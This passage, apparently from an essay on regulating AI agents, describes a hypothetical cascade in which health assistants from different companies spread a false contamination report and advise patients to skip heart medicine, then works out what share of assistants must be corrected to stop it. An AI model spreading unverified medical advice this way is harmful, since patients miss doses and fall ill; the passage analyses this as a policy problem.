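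In the open setting, a regulator has to look for services that many agents depend on. A payment network can refuse suspicious transfers, and a cloud provider can shut down the machines it rents out, even if neither knows who owns the agents. These companies can act as an exchange would, but only for harms that pass through their systems.

### A cascade that no operator can halt

Some harms do not pass through any such system. In a hypothetical case, many people ask personal assistants from different companies about their health. A false report that a common heart medicine is contaminated leads a few assistants to advise people to wait before taking the next dose. Other assistants find this advice online, treat it as confirmation of the report and repeat it. Within a day, thousands of patients have stopped taking their medicine.

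Regulators have no market to close here, because the harm consists of people missing doses. IDs might help investigators trace the advice, but each assistant has only repeated what several sources appeared to say. Nobody has set a limit on missed doses, and nobody could count them quickly enough to enforce one. Hospitals would report the harm only when patients became ill, and no company can reverse a missed dose the way an exchange can cancel a trade.

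A partial halt might still be enough. Suppose each assistant that gives the false advice leads an average of 1.5 others to repeat it. The advice keeps spreading because the number is above 1. If companies that run 80% of the assistants correct the error, and the assistants influence one another more or less at random, each remaining source will reach only 0.3 new ones, and the advice will die out. In general, if each source would otherwise influence k others, the share of assistants that companies must correct is more than:

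1 − 1/k

If k is 1.5, correcting just over a third of the assistants is enough. If k is 10, the companies must correct more than 90%, since correcting only 80% would still leave each source reaching two others. Nobody would know k when the advice began to spread, so it would be sensible to correct as many assistants as possible at once.

This fails if most of the assistants run on models their owners have downloaded, or if the companies that could correct the assistants learn of the error too late. Health authorities would then have to reach patients directly through doctors, pharmacies and broadcasters, as they would if people had spread the rumour.
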